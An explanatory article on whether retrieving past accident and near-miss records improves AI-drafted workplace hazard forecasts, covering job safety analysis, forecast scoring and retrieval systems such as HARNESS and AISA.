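# Do records of past incidents improve AI forecasts of hazards in new work plans?

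## What is a hazard forecast, and what would count as improving it?

A hazard forecast is a prediction, made before a job starts, of what could go wrong during the work. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not it does. An unguarded pulley is a hazard even on days when nobody touches it. Planners have long made such forecasts from experience and general knowledge. Some research groups have now built AI systems that take a written job plan, search a database of past accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) for similar work, and draft a forecast from the results. Here, "AI risk forecast" means a forecast of workplace hazards, not of dangers from AI itself. Whether past records improve these forecasts is an open question, and the answer depends on what "forecast" and "better" mean.

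### From a work plan to a forecast

Suppose a city water department has to replace a leaking valve in a pit under a street. The pit is a confined space, which means it is large enough for a worker to enter but has limited ways in and out and is unsuited to continuous occupancy. A supervisor writes a work plan that describes the job's steps, equipment, location and safety measures.

Next comes a job safety analysis (JSA). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, calls the same practice a job hazard analysis. Employers who follow OSHA's *Job Hazard Analysis* (2002) watch a worker do the job, list each step, ask what can go wrong at that step, and choose controls, meaning measures that remove a hazard or limit the harm it can do. For the valve job, part of the result might look like this:

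| Step | Hazard | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off the water | A second feed keeps the pipe full | Close and lock valves on both sides; check that the pipe is empty |
| Climb into the pit | Too little oxygen | Test the air from the street; ventilate |
| Lift out the old valve | The load falls on someone | Use a rated hoist; keep people out from under it |

The forecast is the middle column of the JSA, which lists the hazards. A crew can't choose a control for a hazard that nobody listed. For this reason, *AISA* (Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich, 2026), a study of an AI assistant for highway construction, argues that the quality of a JSA depends almost entirely on the planner's foresight.

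Workers have died from the hazards in the first two rows. *Two Workers Die in Underground Valve Pit in Oklahoma* (1986), from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, describes a three-man crew that went to shut off the water to a broken main. One man climbed down through a 22-inch manhole and called for help several minutes later. A second went in after him, and both died of asphyxia. Nobody had opened the pit for three years, and a test of another pit two miles downstream showed 3.0 per cent oxygen; OSHA classes anything below 19.5 per cent as deficient. The Massachusetts FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work, found that a valve foreman collapsed within four minutes of entering a similar chamber in 1992. For the second feed, SAFTENG's *PRCS Fatality*, an account on a private safety site, describes a city worker who died by engulfment in 2023 while repairing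 a valve in a vault, having shut off the water on only one side.

### Three predictions under one name

A planner who follows OSHA's guide has to answer, among other questions, what can go wrong, what the consequences would be, and how likely it is. People call any of these answers a forecast, whether it is a hazard list, a harm forecast or a probability forecast. Past records do not help equally with all three.

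One record can be enough to improve the hazard list, because a single case shows that a mistake is possible, however rare it is. OSHA's *Employees Exposed to Oxygen Deficient Atmosphere in Vault*, from 1987, describes a crew that was changing a regulator on a gas line at the bottom of a vault. The line had a tap on the wrong side of the shut-off valve, so the regulator stayed under pressure even with the valve closed. A planner working from general knowledge would write "close the valve", but might add "check for another way into the line" after reading this record.

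A harm forecast needs more cases, because the planner wants to know both the usual outcome and the worst one. *Fatal occupational injuries involving confined spaces* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2020) counts 1,030 deaths from 2011 to 2018. Trench collapses killed 168 of these workers, falls to a lower level 156, and inhalation of a harmful substance 126; another 39 died from lack of oxygen and 21 drowned. These figures help a planner decide which hazards to take seriously, but they cover only deaths, so they can't show how often bad air in a pit kills someone and how often it only causes a headache.

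Incident records alone are not enough for the probability forecast, because they omit the jobs that went right. OSHA's guide does not account for this. It advises planners to consider the likelihood of a recurrence high if near misses or actual cases have happened, so one accident in ten pit entries would get the same rating as one in a hundred thousand. This is defensible as a rule of caution, since a pulley guard is cheap and the guide also includes a check for one, but it does not yield a probability.

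### What the databases hold

Incident records come from reporting schemes, each with its own rules about what goes in.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear sites and national laboratories, requires its contractors to report events that meet any of 70 criteria. DOE's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) sorts these criteria into ten groups, from operational emergencies to management concerns, and lets programme offices keep the least serious events in local systems. DOE's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) counts 4,027 reports, of which 369 were at the highest of three levels of seriousness and 288 were near misses. Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast against these records because only approved staff and contractors have access.

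OSHA publishes its Severe Injury Reports. Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report every work injury that leads to inpatient hospital treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* covers 9,034 reports, each with a short narrative and codes for details such as the event and the injured body part. The dataset leaves out deaths and near misses, and OSHA estimates that federal OSHA covers only about half of US workers.

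NASA runs a voluntary reporting scheme for aviation, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* says that pilots, controllers, technicians and others have submitted over 2 million confidential reports since 1976, including reports of near misses. The narratives are detailed, but NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them. The FAA calls the reports potentially very effective for identifying hazards, but cautions against using them to estimate frequencies, saying they "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends" because they represent an unknown portion of similar events.

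The difficulty remains even when reporting is compulsory. DOE's reports on the status of its facilities rose from 227 in fiscal year 2022 to 302 in fiscal year 2023. The rise coincided with a cluster of reports from a single site with faults in its fire protection system, so interpreting it as growing danger at every DOE site would have been a mistake. DOE warns that counts alone explain little and suggests dividing them by a measure such as hours worked.

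### Base rates, reference classes and exposure

The missing quantity is exposure, the amount of work done, in jobs or hours, including work in which nothing went wrong. If a water department has had 4 incidents in 2,000 pit entries, its exposure is 2,000 entries. Its base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, is 1 in 500. The group is called the reference class, and here it is the department's own pit entries.

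Adjusting for exposure, here the number of full-time workers, can change which sector looks more dangerous. For 2024, OSHA counted 1,699 hospitalisations and amputations in construction and 148 in utilities, but the rates per 100,000 full-time workers were 21.1 and 25.3, so utilities were slightly worse. OSHA's figures for all sectors, 9,755 events and a rate of 6.7, imply about 146 million workers. That is roughly the entire US workforce, but the reports cover only about half of it. The true rates for covered workers are therefore probably about twice as high, and the order of construction and utilities could change if one has a larger share of its workers in states outside federal coverage.

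The choice of reference class matters as much, and the data don't determine which class to use. Inhalation accounts for 12 per cent of all 1,030 confined-space deaths, but for 27 (44 per cent) of the 61 deaths that BLS could place in sewers, manholes and storm drains. Those spaces are much more like a valve pit than confined spaces in general are, but 61 deaths over eight years is a small sample, and a narrower class, such as water-valve pits, might contain only a handful. Both percentages are shares of deaths, so neither gives the chance that a worker who climbs into a manhole will die there. Calculating that would require a count of how often people climb in, which BLS does not have.

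### How to score a forecast

A hazard list can be scored on precision, the share of listed hazards that are real, and recall, the share of real hazards that are listed. A system can raise its recall by listing everything, but then nobody will read the list. Measuring recall also requires a complete list of the real hazards. No such list exists for a job that nobody has done yet, so researchers have to ask experts to write one or rely on what later went wrong.

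Probabilities need other measures. Take twenty valve jobs, four of which turn out to have an incident of some kind. A forecaster flags ten of them as risky, and three of the four incidents fall in that group. Precision is 3/10 and recall is 3/4. Now give three forecasters some probabilities:

| Forecaster | Ten flagged jobs (3 incidents) | Ten other jobs (1 incident) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
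| Careful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.150 |
| Alarmed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.195 |
| Base rate only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.160 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower scores are better. For the careful forecaster, the three flagged jobs that had incidents each add (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the seven that didn't each add 0.09. Among the other jobs, the one with an incident adds 0.81 and the nine without each add 0.01. The total is 3.0, and dividing by the twenty jobs gives a score of 0.150.

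The alarmed forecaster flagged the same jobs, with the same precision and recall, and yet did worse than someone who gave 0.2 every time without reading a single plan. The fault lies in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies: of the jobs with a forecast of 0.6, only three in ten went wrong. A standard breakdown of the score, the Murphy decomposition, separates this fault from the forecaster's skill at telling jobs apart:

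Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.16 for all three forecasters because it depends only on the overall incident rate. Resolution measures how far the two groups' incident rates are from the overall rate, and it is 0.01 for both forecasters who sorted the jobs. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration. It is zero for the careful forecaster and 0.045 for the alarmed one. Past records could therefore improve a probability forecast by supplying a sound base rate or by showing which jobs differ from the average, and a system might use them successfully for only one of these.

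Matching the base rate is a demanding test. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search or background material. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models from 2025 did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small Qwen model did worse, at 0.234. Some of the questions resolved before the training data of the newer Claude models ended, which could have improved their scores, though the Claude model with the earliest cutoff scored best. The constant forecast also had an advantage, because the researchers computed it from the outcomes of the same questions, whereas a safety planner has to estimate the base rate beforehand.

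When events are rare, raw scores are nearly useless without such a comparison. If one job in a thousand goes wrong, a forecaster who says 0.001 every time gets a Brier score of about 0.001. That is close to a perfect score, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which job to worry about. Smetana and colleagues had the same problem with plain accuracy. They asked several models whether each of 100 accident narratives involved an amputation. The researchers had labelled none of the narratives as involving one, so a model that answered "no" every time scored 100 per cent.

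Workplace forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, which is mostly not a problem in prediction markets. If a crew ventilates a pit because of a forecast and so prevents an accident, the forecast counts as a false alarm. A fair test of probabilities needs jobs whose crews never saw the forecast, or some way to account for the controls that crews added because of it.

### Why a plausible mechanism does not settle the matter

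Past records improve a hazard forecast if the same planner, or the same language model, forecasts better with them than without them. The baseline is unaided judgement, which is a forecast made from general knowledge with no past cases supplied. An experienced planner already remembers accidents, and a language model's training data probably included many public accident reports, so the records have to add to that knowledge.

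There is a good argument that records of past incidents will improve AI hazard forecasts. OSHA's guide already tells employers to review their accident history before they analyse a job. Smetana and colleagues point out that planners mostly neglect these records because they must search thousands of free-text narratives by hand. A fast search would remove that obstacle, but their experiment measured whether the search found accidents from the right kind of work, not whether anyone wrote a better plan as a result. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on 65,107 DOE safety documents and leaves measuring the system's accuracy and agreement with experts to future work.

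A successful search can still change nothing, because the records it finds may describe hazards the planner had already listed. The records may also draw attention away from a hazard that has no record yet, or make a vivid but rare accident seem likely. Even when a hazard has been written down, the workers who face it may not know about it. In Oklahoma, city policy already required crews to test the air in confined spaces before entering, but nobody tested the pit. NIOSH recommended, among other things, that employers make certain their workers know the hazards of their tasks.

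## How does a system match a new plan with past incidents?

HARNESS, which Das and colleagues built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and presented in November 2025, uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In this method, a search supplies documents to a language model before the model writes its answer. The search selects only a few of 65,107 documents, and if it misses the record of a relevant incident, the model can't use that record to improve its forecast.

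### Turning text into numbers

The HARNESS documents come from four collections at several DOE institutions and date from 1990 to 2024. They include formal event reports, lessons-learned narratives and injury reports. Half are shorter than about 680 words, but the longest has 63,337, so the software first cuts every document into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of "unsecured ladder on slope" and "ladder placed on uneven surface". The two phrases share few words, but their embeddings are close because they describe nearly the same hazard. A search for the word "slope" would find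 only the first.

HARNESS measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of a chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their vector lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

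### One plan through HARNESS

Suppose a DOE site's plan for the valve job described earlier reads, "Enter the pit, replace the leaking valve and lift the old one out with a hoist." GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first interprets the plan and, if it covers several tasks, splits it into separate searches. This plan might become one search for entering the pit and replacing the valve, and another for the lift.

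Take the entry search, and say its embedding is (2, 2, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three made-up ones are enough to follow the arithmetic. GPT-4o writes several versions of the search in other words, and HARNESS keeps a version only if its cosine similarity to the original is high enough, typically at least 0.8. "Confined-space entry to repair a valve", at (6, 3, 2), scores

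(2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 = 0.95

and stays. "Repair a leaking pipe", at (0, 1, 0), scores only 0.67, so HARNESS drops it. Without this cut-off, the search could drift towards every leak in the database.

HARNESS then collects the nearest chunks for each remaining version of the search and discards any chunk whose best score is below 0.5. Three invented records would fare like this:

| Record | Embedding | Original search | Rewritten search | Result |
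|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker collapses in an unventilated tank | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.86 | Kept |
| Valve leaks in an office washroom | (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Pallet falls from a forklift | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.29 | Discarded |

With the original wording alone, the collapse and the washroom leak get the same score, although only the collapse matters to someone climbing into a pit. The rewritten search gives them different scores. The forklift record misses the cut-off even though the plan involves a suspended load, but the separate search for the lift can still retrieve it. If that search has the embedding (0, 3, 4), the forklift record scores 0.80. If GPT-4o had treated the whole job as one search, the planner would not have seen this record.

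Cosine scores are crude because the embedding model processes the plan and the record separately. HARNESS therefore passes the surviving chunks to a cross-encoder, a model that takes the query and one chunk together and returns a single relevance score:

score = f_cross(query, chunk)

A cross-encoder is more likely to rank the washroom leak low, because nobody in that record entered anything. It must run separately on each pair of texts, which would be slow across the whole database, so HARNESS uses it only to reorder the shortlist. HARNESS then gives GPT-4o the query and the top-ranked chunks, and GPT-4o writes its answer from those chunks. None of these formulas includes a date, so a record from 1990 is scored the same way as one from 2024.

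The rest of the system turns this material into a report on the plan. One component lists the ways the job could fail, with the causes and effects of each. Others extract pairs of hazards and controls from the text and check whether every hazard has a control. For the valve job, the record of the collapse might lead the system to list the failure "air turns bad after the first test". If the plan has only one air test, before entry, the report should flag a missing control. HARNESS also links its proposed measures to the laboratory's policies and outside regulations. Experts then review the predictions and can correct them.

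### How good are the matches?

Finding every document in the database that is relevant to a plan would mean reading them all, so Das and colleagues used pooling. They ran six versions of the search on five test plans and took the top ten documents from each version for each plan. Annotators then scored the relevance of up to 25 different documents per plan on a three-point scale. The precision and recall figures below cover the first five results for each plan, or 25 results per version.

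| Version of the search | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 0.243 | 23 |
| Titles only | 0.88 | 0.234 | 22 |
| Rule-based keywords | 0.80 | 0.212 | 20 |
| Keywords only | 0.76 | 0.196 | 19 |
| Hybrid with ten keywords | 0.72 | 0.184 | 18 |
| Embeddings only | 0.68 | 0.177 | 17 |

HARNESS uses the hybrid, which adds document titles, the cross-encoder and keywords from a language model to the embedding search. Its recall is only 0.243 because it returns just five documents per plan. A precision of 0.92 means that 4.6 of those five are relevant on average, and if 4.6 documents are 24.3 per cent of all the relevant ones, the total is about 19. Five relevant results would therefore give a recall of 5/19, or about 0.26, so the hybrid came close to the highest recall possible.

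The same arithmetic makes the precision less impressive. If about 19 of at most 25 judged documents were relevant, picking five of them at random would have given a precision of roughly 0.76 on average. Two of the six versions scored lower. This suggests that the annotators judged relevance generously. It isn't evidence against searching, because the judged documents were already search results. Recall across the full database is also unknown, because nobody judged the documents that all six versions missed.

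With only five plans, small differences mean very little, such as the hybrid's lead of one document over a search of titles alone. The results for embeddings alone are more informative. Das and colleagues report a mean of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.371, and only one set of five scores fits those figures: five relevant documents for two plans, four for another, three for another, and none for the last. The hybrid found at least three for every plan, so the extra signals seem to have helped mostly on the plan where embeddings alone found none.

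### Why a wood chipper is easier to match than a pothole

AISA, the University of Pittsburgh's August 2026 system for highway construction, uses a simpler search. It embeds a description of the planned activity and the accident narratives, then ranks the narratives by their cosine similarity to the description, with no rewriting or cross-encoder. Its designers wanted software that could run on a contractor's own computers so that sensitive reports wouldn't have to go to a cloud provider.

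Smetana and colleagues tested the search on 965 OSHA accident narratives. Their group had already assigned each narrative to one of 46 activities in the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation's safety manual, and a result counted as relevant only if it had been assigned to the right activity. The figures are averages over the activities, and the last row shows what a random order would give.

| Embedding model | Runs locally? | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 100 |
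|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | No | 0.231 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | No | 0.192 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-Embedding-0.6b | Yes | 0.138 | 0.489 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | Yes | 0.155 | 0.470 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Yes | 0.172 | 0.462 |
| Random order | | 0.010 | 0.104 |

All five models did far better than chance. OpenAI's cloud models scored best, so a contractor who keeps everything on site has to accept lower scores. With any of the models, a crew that reads only ten narratives before a shift would miss most of the relevant accidents. As in the HARNESS test, this is partly because ten results are too few to cover them all. One activity had 82 relevant narratives, so ten results could include at most 12 per cent of them.

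Results varied widely between activities, which the overall averages don't show. Smetana and colleagues scored each activity by average precision, the mean of the precision at the rank of each relevant narrative. For example, the best model ranked the two narratives about towed brooms first and third, which gives (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Chipping brush with a wood chipper scored a perfect 1.00, also from two narratives, and erecting or dismantling scaffolds scored 0.62 from 26. General patching of road surfaces scored 0.026 from 27 narratives, which is no better than random order. The only narrative about flushing pipes ranked roughly 83rd.

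Search works better for some activities than others mostly because of the words used in the reports. A report of a wood-chipping accident will almost certainly name the chipper, and few other accidents involve one. A report about a worker hit by a lorry while patching a road may mention the lorry, the cones and the traffic but never the patching, and reports from similar jobs, such as cutting back the road shoulder, contain the same words. Some results counted as errors may still be useful. Each narrative had only one label, so an accident labelled as shoulder cutting counted as an error in a search for patching, even if it could have happened on either job. Smetana and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds. They also tried only one description of each activity, and another wording might have given different results.

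The experiment by Smetana and colleagues also casts some doubt on how Das and colleagues chose the embedding model for HARNESS. Das and colleagues compared four models by how well HARNESS answered 100 questions about 15 documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did best, with 75.3 per cent correct, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did worst, with 60.1 per cent. Smetana and colleagues found a similar order when they searched industry documents for answers to questions: a smaller Qwen model beat both OpenAI models. But the order reversed when they matched activities with accidents. Answering questions about documents is a different task from finding accidents that resemble a plan, so Das and colleagues may have chosen their model using the wrong task. This is only a suspicion, because the two Qwen models differ in size, but it would be easy to check.

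### Matching before language models

Software that compares new work with old accidents is much older than RAG. In *Learning the Lessons from Past Accidents*, Jefferson, Chung and Kletz criticised the chemical industry's accident databases for relying on keywords. A search for "sulphuric acid" would find very few cases, while a search for "acid" would find many more, including accidents that had nothing to do with the fluid's acidity. They instead used case-based reasoning, which handles a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its lessons. Their prototype had a hand-built hierarchy that classed reactors and tanks as vessels, and loading and unloading as transfers. It first looked for an exact match of chemical, equipment and operation, and if it found none, it relaxed the conditions one by one.

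Goh (2004), in *A Case-Based Reasoning Approach to Construction Safety Risk Assessment*, worked out a finer method for building sites. People coded every job and every accident by the action, the object worked on, the equipment, the location, and any nearby objects and actions. Harm usually comes from an uncontrolled release of energy or a harmful substance, and each of these variables is somewhere it could come from. To compare two values of a variable, the system looks up the concepts behind them, each of which has a weight:

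similarity = shared weight / (shared weight + unshared weight)

The concepts that "excavate" and "extract" share have a total weight of 2.0, and the concepts that differ have a total weight of 1.3, so the pair's similarity score is 2.0/3.3, or 0.61. "Excavate" and "hack" score 0.41, because hacking relies on rapid blows and brings other dangers. Concepts directly linked to a hazard got higher weights. The score for a whole case is a weighted average over its variables, each weighted from 1 to 5 by how much it mattered in the old accident.

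Goh tried the system on one scenario, a lorry crane unloading a bundle of timber, with 59 incidents from a railway project and ten old risk assessments. One of the five incidents it retrieved involved a finger trapped between steel beams during unloading. Steel beams and timber strips had a similarity of only 0.18, but the action and the crane matched exactly, so the case scored

(5 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.18 + 3 × 1.00) / 11 = 0.78

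The system added five events from past incidents, including trapped fingers, which the closest old risk assessment did not list. It also deleted seven events from that assessment, including a soil collapse, because the old job was in a trench and the new one was at a site entrance. This shows that old cases can extend a hazard list, but it is one scenario, and Goh and Chua did not compare the result with what a planner would have written unaided. They published the coding scheme and the search in *Case-Based Reasoning for Construction Hazard Identification* (2009), and the deletions and additions in *Case-Based Reasoning Approach to Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2010).

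Goh's system was limited by labour, because someone had to code each accident and rate its variables before the system could use it. Goh acknowledged that the collection would need consistent effort to cover a wide range of work. Other systems searched free text directly. *A Case-Based Reasoning System for Knowledge and Experience Reuse* describes one that compared weighted word counts by cosine similarity and used lists of synonyms to improve the results. Embeddings made these lists unnecessary. A language model can also take a plan as a planner would normally write it, while Goh's users had to fill in a form. These changes allowed databases to grow from 59 incidents to tens of thousands of documents.

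A user of Goh's system could see that the steel beams matched because of the action and the crane, and could disagree, but a cosine similarity of 0.67 doesn't explain why two cases match. Goh's system also had an explicit rule for removing the soil collapse, whereas a RAG system relies on the language model to filter out retrieved hazards that don't apply.

### Similar words and similar causes

The more serious loss is information about causes. Goh's weights gave priority to whatever could hurt someone. A general-purpose embedding captures what a text is about without giving hazards extra weight, so it can match two texts on the same subject even when the dangers differ.

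Suppose one crew has to replace a leaking valve in a pit on a cold-water main, and another has to do the same on a steam main. Both plans tell the crew to isolate the line, enter the pit, unbolt the valve and hoist it out. The plans may differ by a single word, so their embeddings would probably be very close. But escaping steam can burn a worker to death, while the main hazards for the cold-water crew would be bad air and flooding. The top five results of a search for the steam job could all be incidents on water mains, and an annotator might well mark all five as relevant.

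The opposite error, missing a useful record, is harder to notice because the record never appears. Jefferson and colleagues describe a road tanker that had carried benzene. The crew boiled it out and tested the air for oxygen and flammable vapour, and a man shovelled sludge inside it for two hours without trouble. Half an hour after his lunch break, he collapsed because the sludge released trapped benzene as he removed it. Suppose the plan for the valve pit includes the line "clear the mud from around the valve". Rotting mud can also hold toxic gas, and digging can release it after the air has passed the test. The mechanism is the same, but the plan shares almost no words with a report about a benzene tanker.

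A hazard search here needs to find what research on stories calls narrative similarity. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition for language software, defines this by patterns of cause and progression and ignores names, objects and settings. In its example, a woman loses her purse and a stranger returns it. A story about a stranger finding a man's lost ring is a closer match than one about a man finding his own lost backpack, although a backpack is more like a purse. People also find this kind of recall difficult. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) cites experiments in which surface resemblance affected which cases people remembered, even though they preferred analogies with the same underlying relations. So an experienced planner may also think of other valves before thinking of a benzene tanker.

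Language models have shown the same weakness. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models did as well as people on analogies between similar-looking stories but often scored below chance when the stories came from different domains. Those results predate the strongest current models, which may do much better. In a system like HARNESS, however, the language model works only with the records the search returns. GPT-4o could in principle rewrite "clear the mud" as "disturbing deposits that release trapped gas", but that version might well score below 0.8 against the original, and HARNESS would then drop it. This rule keeps the search on topic but makes distant analogies harder to find. Smetana and colleagues mention that a language model could instead search the documents itself, without embeddings.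 This could be more accurate but is more complex.

Matching is hard partly because an accident report mixes several kinds of information, and a plan contains only some of them. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026) trained models to separate these kinds. They split French accident narratives into single facts, and experts labelled each fact as a work situation, an unfavourable condition, an accident event or a consequence. The models learned from 42,244 facts about construction accidents and were tested on facts from metalworking, from chemicals and plastics, and from a private company's records. A model based on word counts reached an average balanced accuracy of 75.0 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and one using general-purpose embeddings reached only 76.9. When the researchers also trained the embedding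 model on the task, accuracy rose to about 85.7, although results were weaker and less stable on the company's records. The study tested labelling rather than searching for accidents, but it suggests that off-the-shelf embeddings, which AISA uses, add little to word counts for telling a cause from its consequence.

Software that can separate the work situation in an old report from the events that followed could compare a new plan with the situation alone, then show the planner the events. An embedding of the whole report also reflects the injury, the ambulance and the investigation, which a plan wouldn't mention. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) applies part of this idea to investigating accidents at sea. It distinguishes similarity of description, cause and outcome, and indexes each report's fields separately so that the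 causal part isn't lost in a long block of text. Goh's hand-coded cases were divided in a similar way in 2004, with the circumstances of the job in one table and the chain of events in another. A language model could now fill in those tables for thousands of reports, which would remove the hand-coding that limited the older systems.

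## Do planners and models find more hazards when shown past incidents?

Several research groups have compared language models with and without retrieved documents, and the models usually scored higher with them. But most of the documents were regulations, company procedures or old job safety analyses. Only one of the comparisons below used incident records, and the researchers chose those at random. None of the groups asked planners to write hazard lists with and without matched incidents, so there is little direct evidence on whether past incidents help planners or models find more hazards.

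### HARNESS and its perfect score

Das and colleagues tested both HARNESS's search and its finished reports. For the reports, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compare twenty chosen at random with their work plans and rate each report from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 5.0 for accuracy, 4.0 each for clarity and usefulness, and 3.0 each for completeness and specificity. Das and colleagues conclude that retrieval effectively prevents unsupported claims.

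The test can't support that conclusion because it included no reports written without retrieval. GPT-4o might have scored 5.0 for accuracy unaided, since a report can be accurate by sticking to safe generalities. The middling scores for completeness and specificity matter more for a hazard list, but are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 had the plan but no list of the hazards the crew actually met, so it had to judge completeness largely from general knowledge, the same unaided judgement that past records are supposed to improve on. It would probably have missed the omission of a hazard known only from an obscure incident.

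All five averages are also whole numbers, which is unlikely with twenty reports unless GPT-4 gave nearly all of them the same marks. If it did, the ratings are little help in telling which reports were good.

### Rules, procedures and old analyses

Other groups did include a version without retrieval. In *AutoJSA*, Xu and Zhao (2025) collected 73 JSAs from a chemical engineering company and adapted a small open model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, to name hazards and their consequences and propose controls. They tried both retrieval and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Each method beat the unmodified model, fine-tuning generally by more, and combining them added nothing. Both methods used finished JSAs, so the result concerns the value of planners' earlier work, which may not reflect past accidents. JSAs from one company also tend to share a house style, and a model could raise its score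 by picking up that style without finding any more hazards.

Fine-tuning did much worse in *LM-DSB* (Zhao, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that writes daily safety bulletins for construction crews, drawing on 37 safety documents from one company. Llama 3-8B, another small model, wrote bulletins for three scenarios in four configurations, and the researchers measured how closely each bulletin matched one written by experts. One of their measures, ROUGE-2, scores how many two-word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

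| Configuration | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.07 |
| Model with retrieval | 0.38 |
| Full system (retrieval, fine-tuning and several cooperating agents) | 0.41 |

Retrieval raised the score almost fivefold, but the score counts word pairs shared with the experts' text, which is a poor measure of hazards found. "Stay clear of the trench edge" and "keep back from the excavation" give the same warning but share no word pairs. The experts probably used the company's standard wording, so a model that copied from the company's documents would score well even if it listed no extra hazards.

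Zhao and colleagues then asked 40 construction management professionals to rate bulletins from the full system, and the average score for completeness was 3.98 out of 5. But the system missed a lethal hazard in the scenario that combined trenching with entry to a confined space. The work was in extreme cold, crews use diesel heaters in the cold, and carbon monoxide from a heater can build up in a trench. The company's documents covered each of these facts separately, and the model failed to connect them. Readers find it much harder to judge what is missing from a bulletin than what is in it. If the professionals rated this one, as the description of the test suggests, they thought it was fairly complete despite the missing hazard.

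This failure also suggests what incident records could add to rules. A regulation on heaters and a regulation on trenches each describe one hazard. A report of a worker overcome by fumes from a heater in a trench would describe the whole chain of events, so the model wouldn't have to work it out. That is a good reason to expect incident records to help, but Zhao and colleagues' collection didn't include any.

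The test with the most capable model also used rules. In *Automating construction safety inspections using a multi-modal vision-language RAG framework*, Wang, Asadi Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write an inspection report on each of 25 photographs of building sites, with and without an Australian code of practice to search. Two researchers with construction experience scored the reports from 1 to 10. With the code, average completeness rose from 5.02 to 7.42 and accuracy from 6.24 to 7.82. When Microsoft's Copilot did the scoring, completeness rose less, from 6.24 to 7.12.

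These are large gains, but the scoring favoured the reports written with the code. Those reports cite its page numbers, so the researchers could easily tell which version they were reading, and the top band for accuracy requires precise use of regulations. In the one example Wang and colleagues print in full, two men are working on a scaffold without high-visibility vests, and the upper man has no harness. GPT-5 alone missed both problems. With the code, it mentioned the vests but wrongly reported that both men wore harnesses. The code could prompt the model to check for protective clothing, but it couldn't correct a misreading of the photograph.

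Wang and colleagues fixed that error by adding a spoken note to each photograph, and their main result comes from this version. In the 39-second note for the scaffold, the speaker says that neither man wears a vest and that one has no harness and could fall, so the system was given the hazards it was supposed to find. The version with photographs alone is a fairer measure of retrieval's effect.

### Random incidents also help

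In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) gave small language models an outcome, such as a diverted flight, and asked for a realistic scenario that could lead to it. Each scenario consists of a short narrative and a set of factors, such as weather, light and phase of flight. The models received either the instructions alone or the instructions plus three past incident reports from NASA's aviation scheme, drawn at random from those with the same outcome.

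They scored the factors by comparing each scenario with 1,993 real reports that the models had not seen and taking the closest one. The measure is the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (factors in both) / (factors in either)

If a scenario has night, icing and climb, and a real report has night, icing and descent, they share two of the four distinct factors, so the distance is 0.5. A lower distance is better. Mascia and colleagues also counted invalid scenarios, which broke the required format or described the wrong outcome. Each figure in the table covers ten outcomes with twenty attempts at each.

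| Model | Distance, no reports | Distance, three reports | Invalid, no reports | Invalid, three reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 4% | 13% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 47% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 39% | 43% |

All three models wrote more realistic scenarios after seeing past reports, but the effect on validity was mixed. Mascia and colleagues report an average improvement in validity of about 52 per cent, but that figure includes fine-tuned versions of the models, which failed at least 86 per cent of the time without examples. For the three unmodified models, the share of valid scenarios rose only from 70 to 74 per cent.

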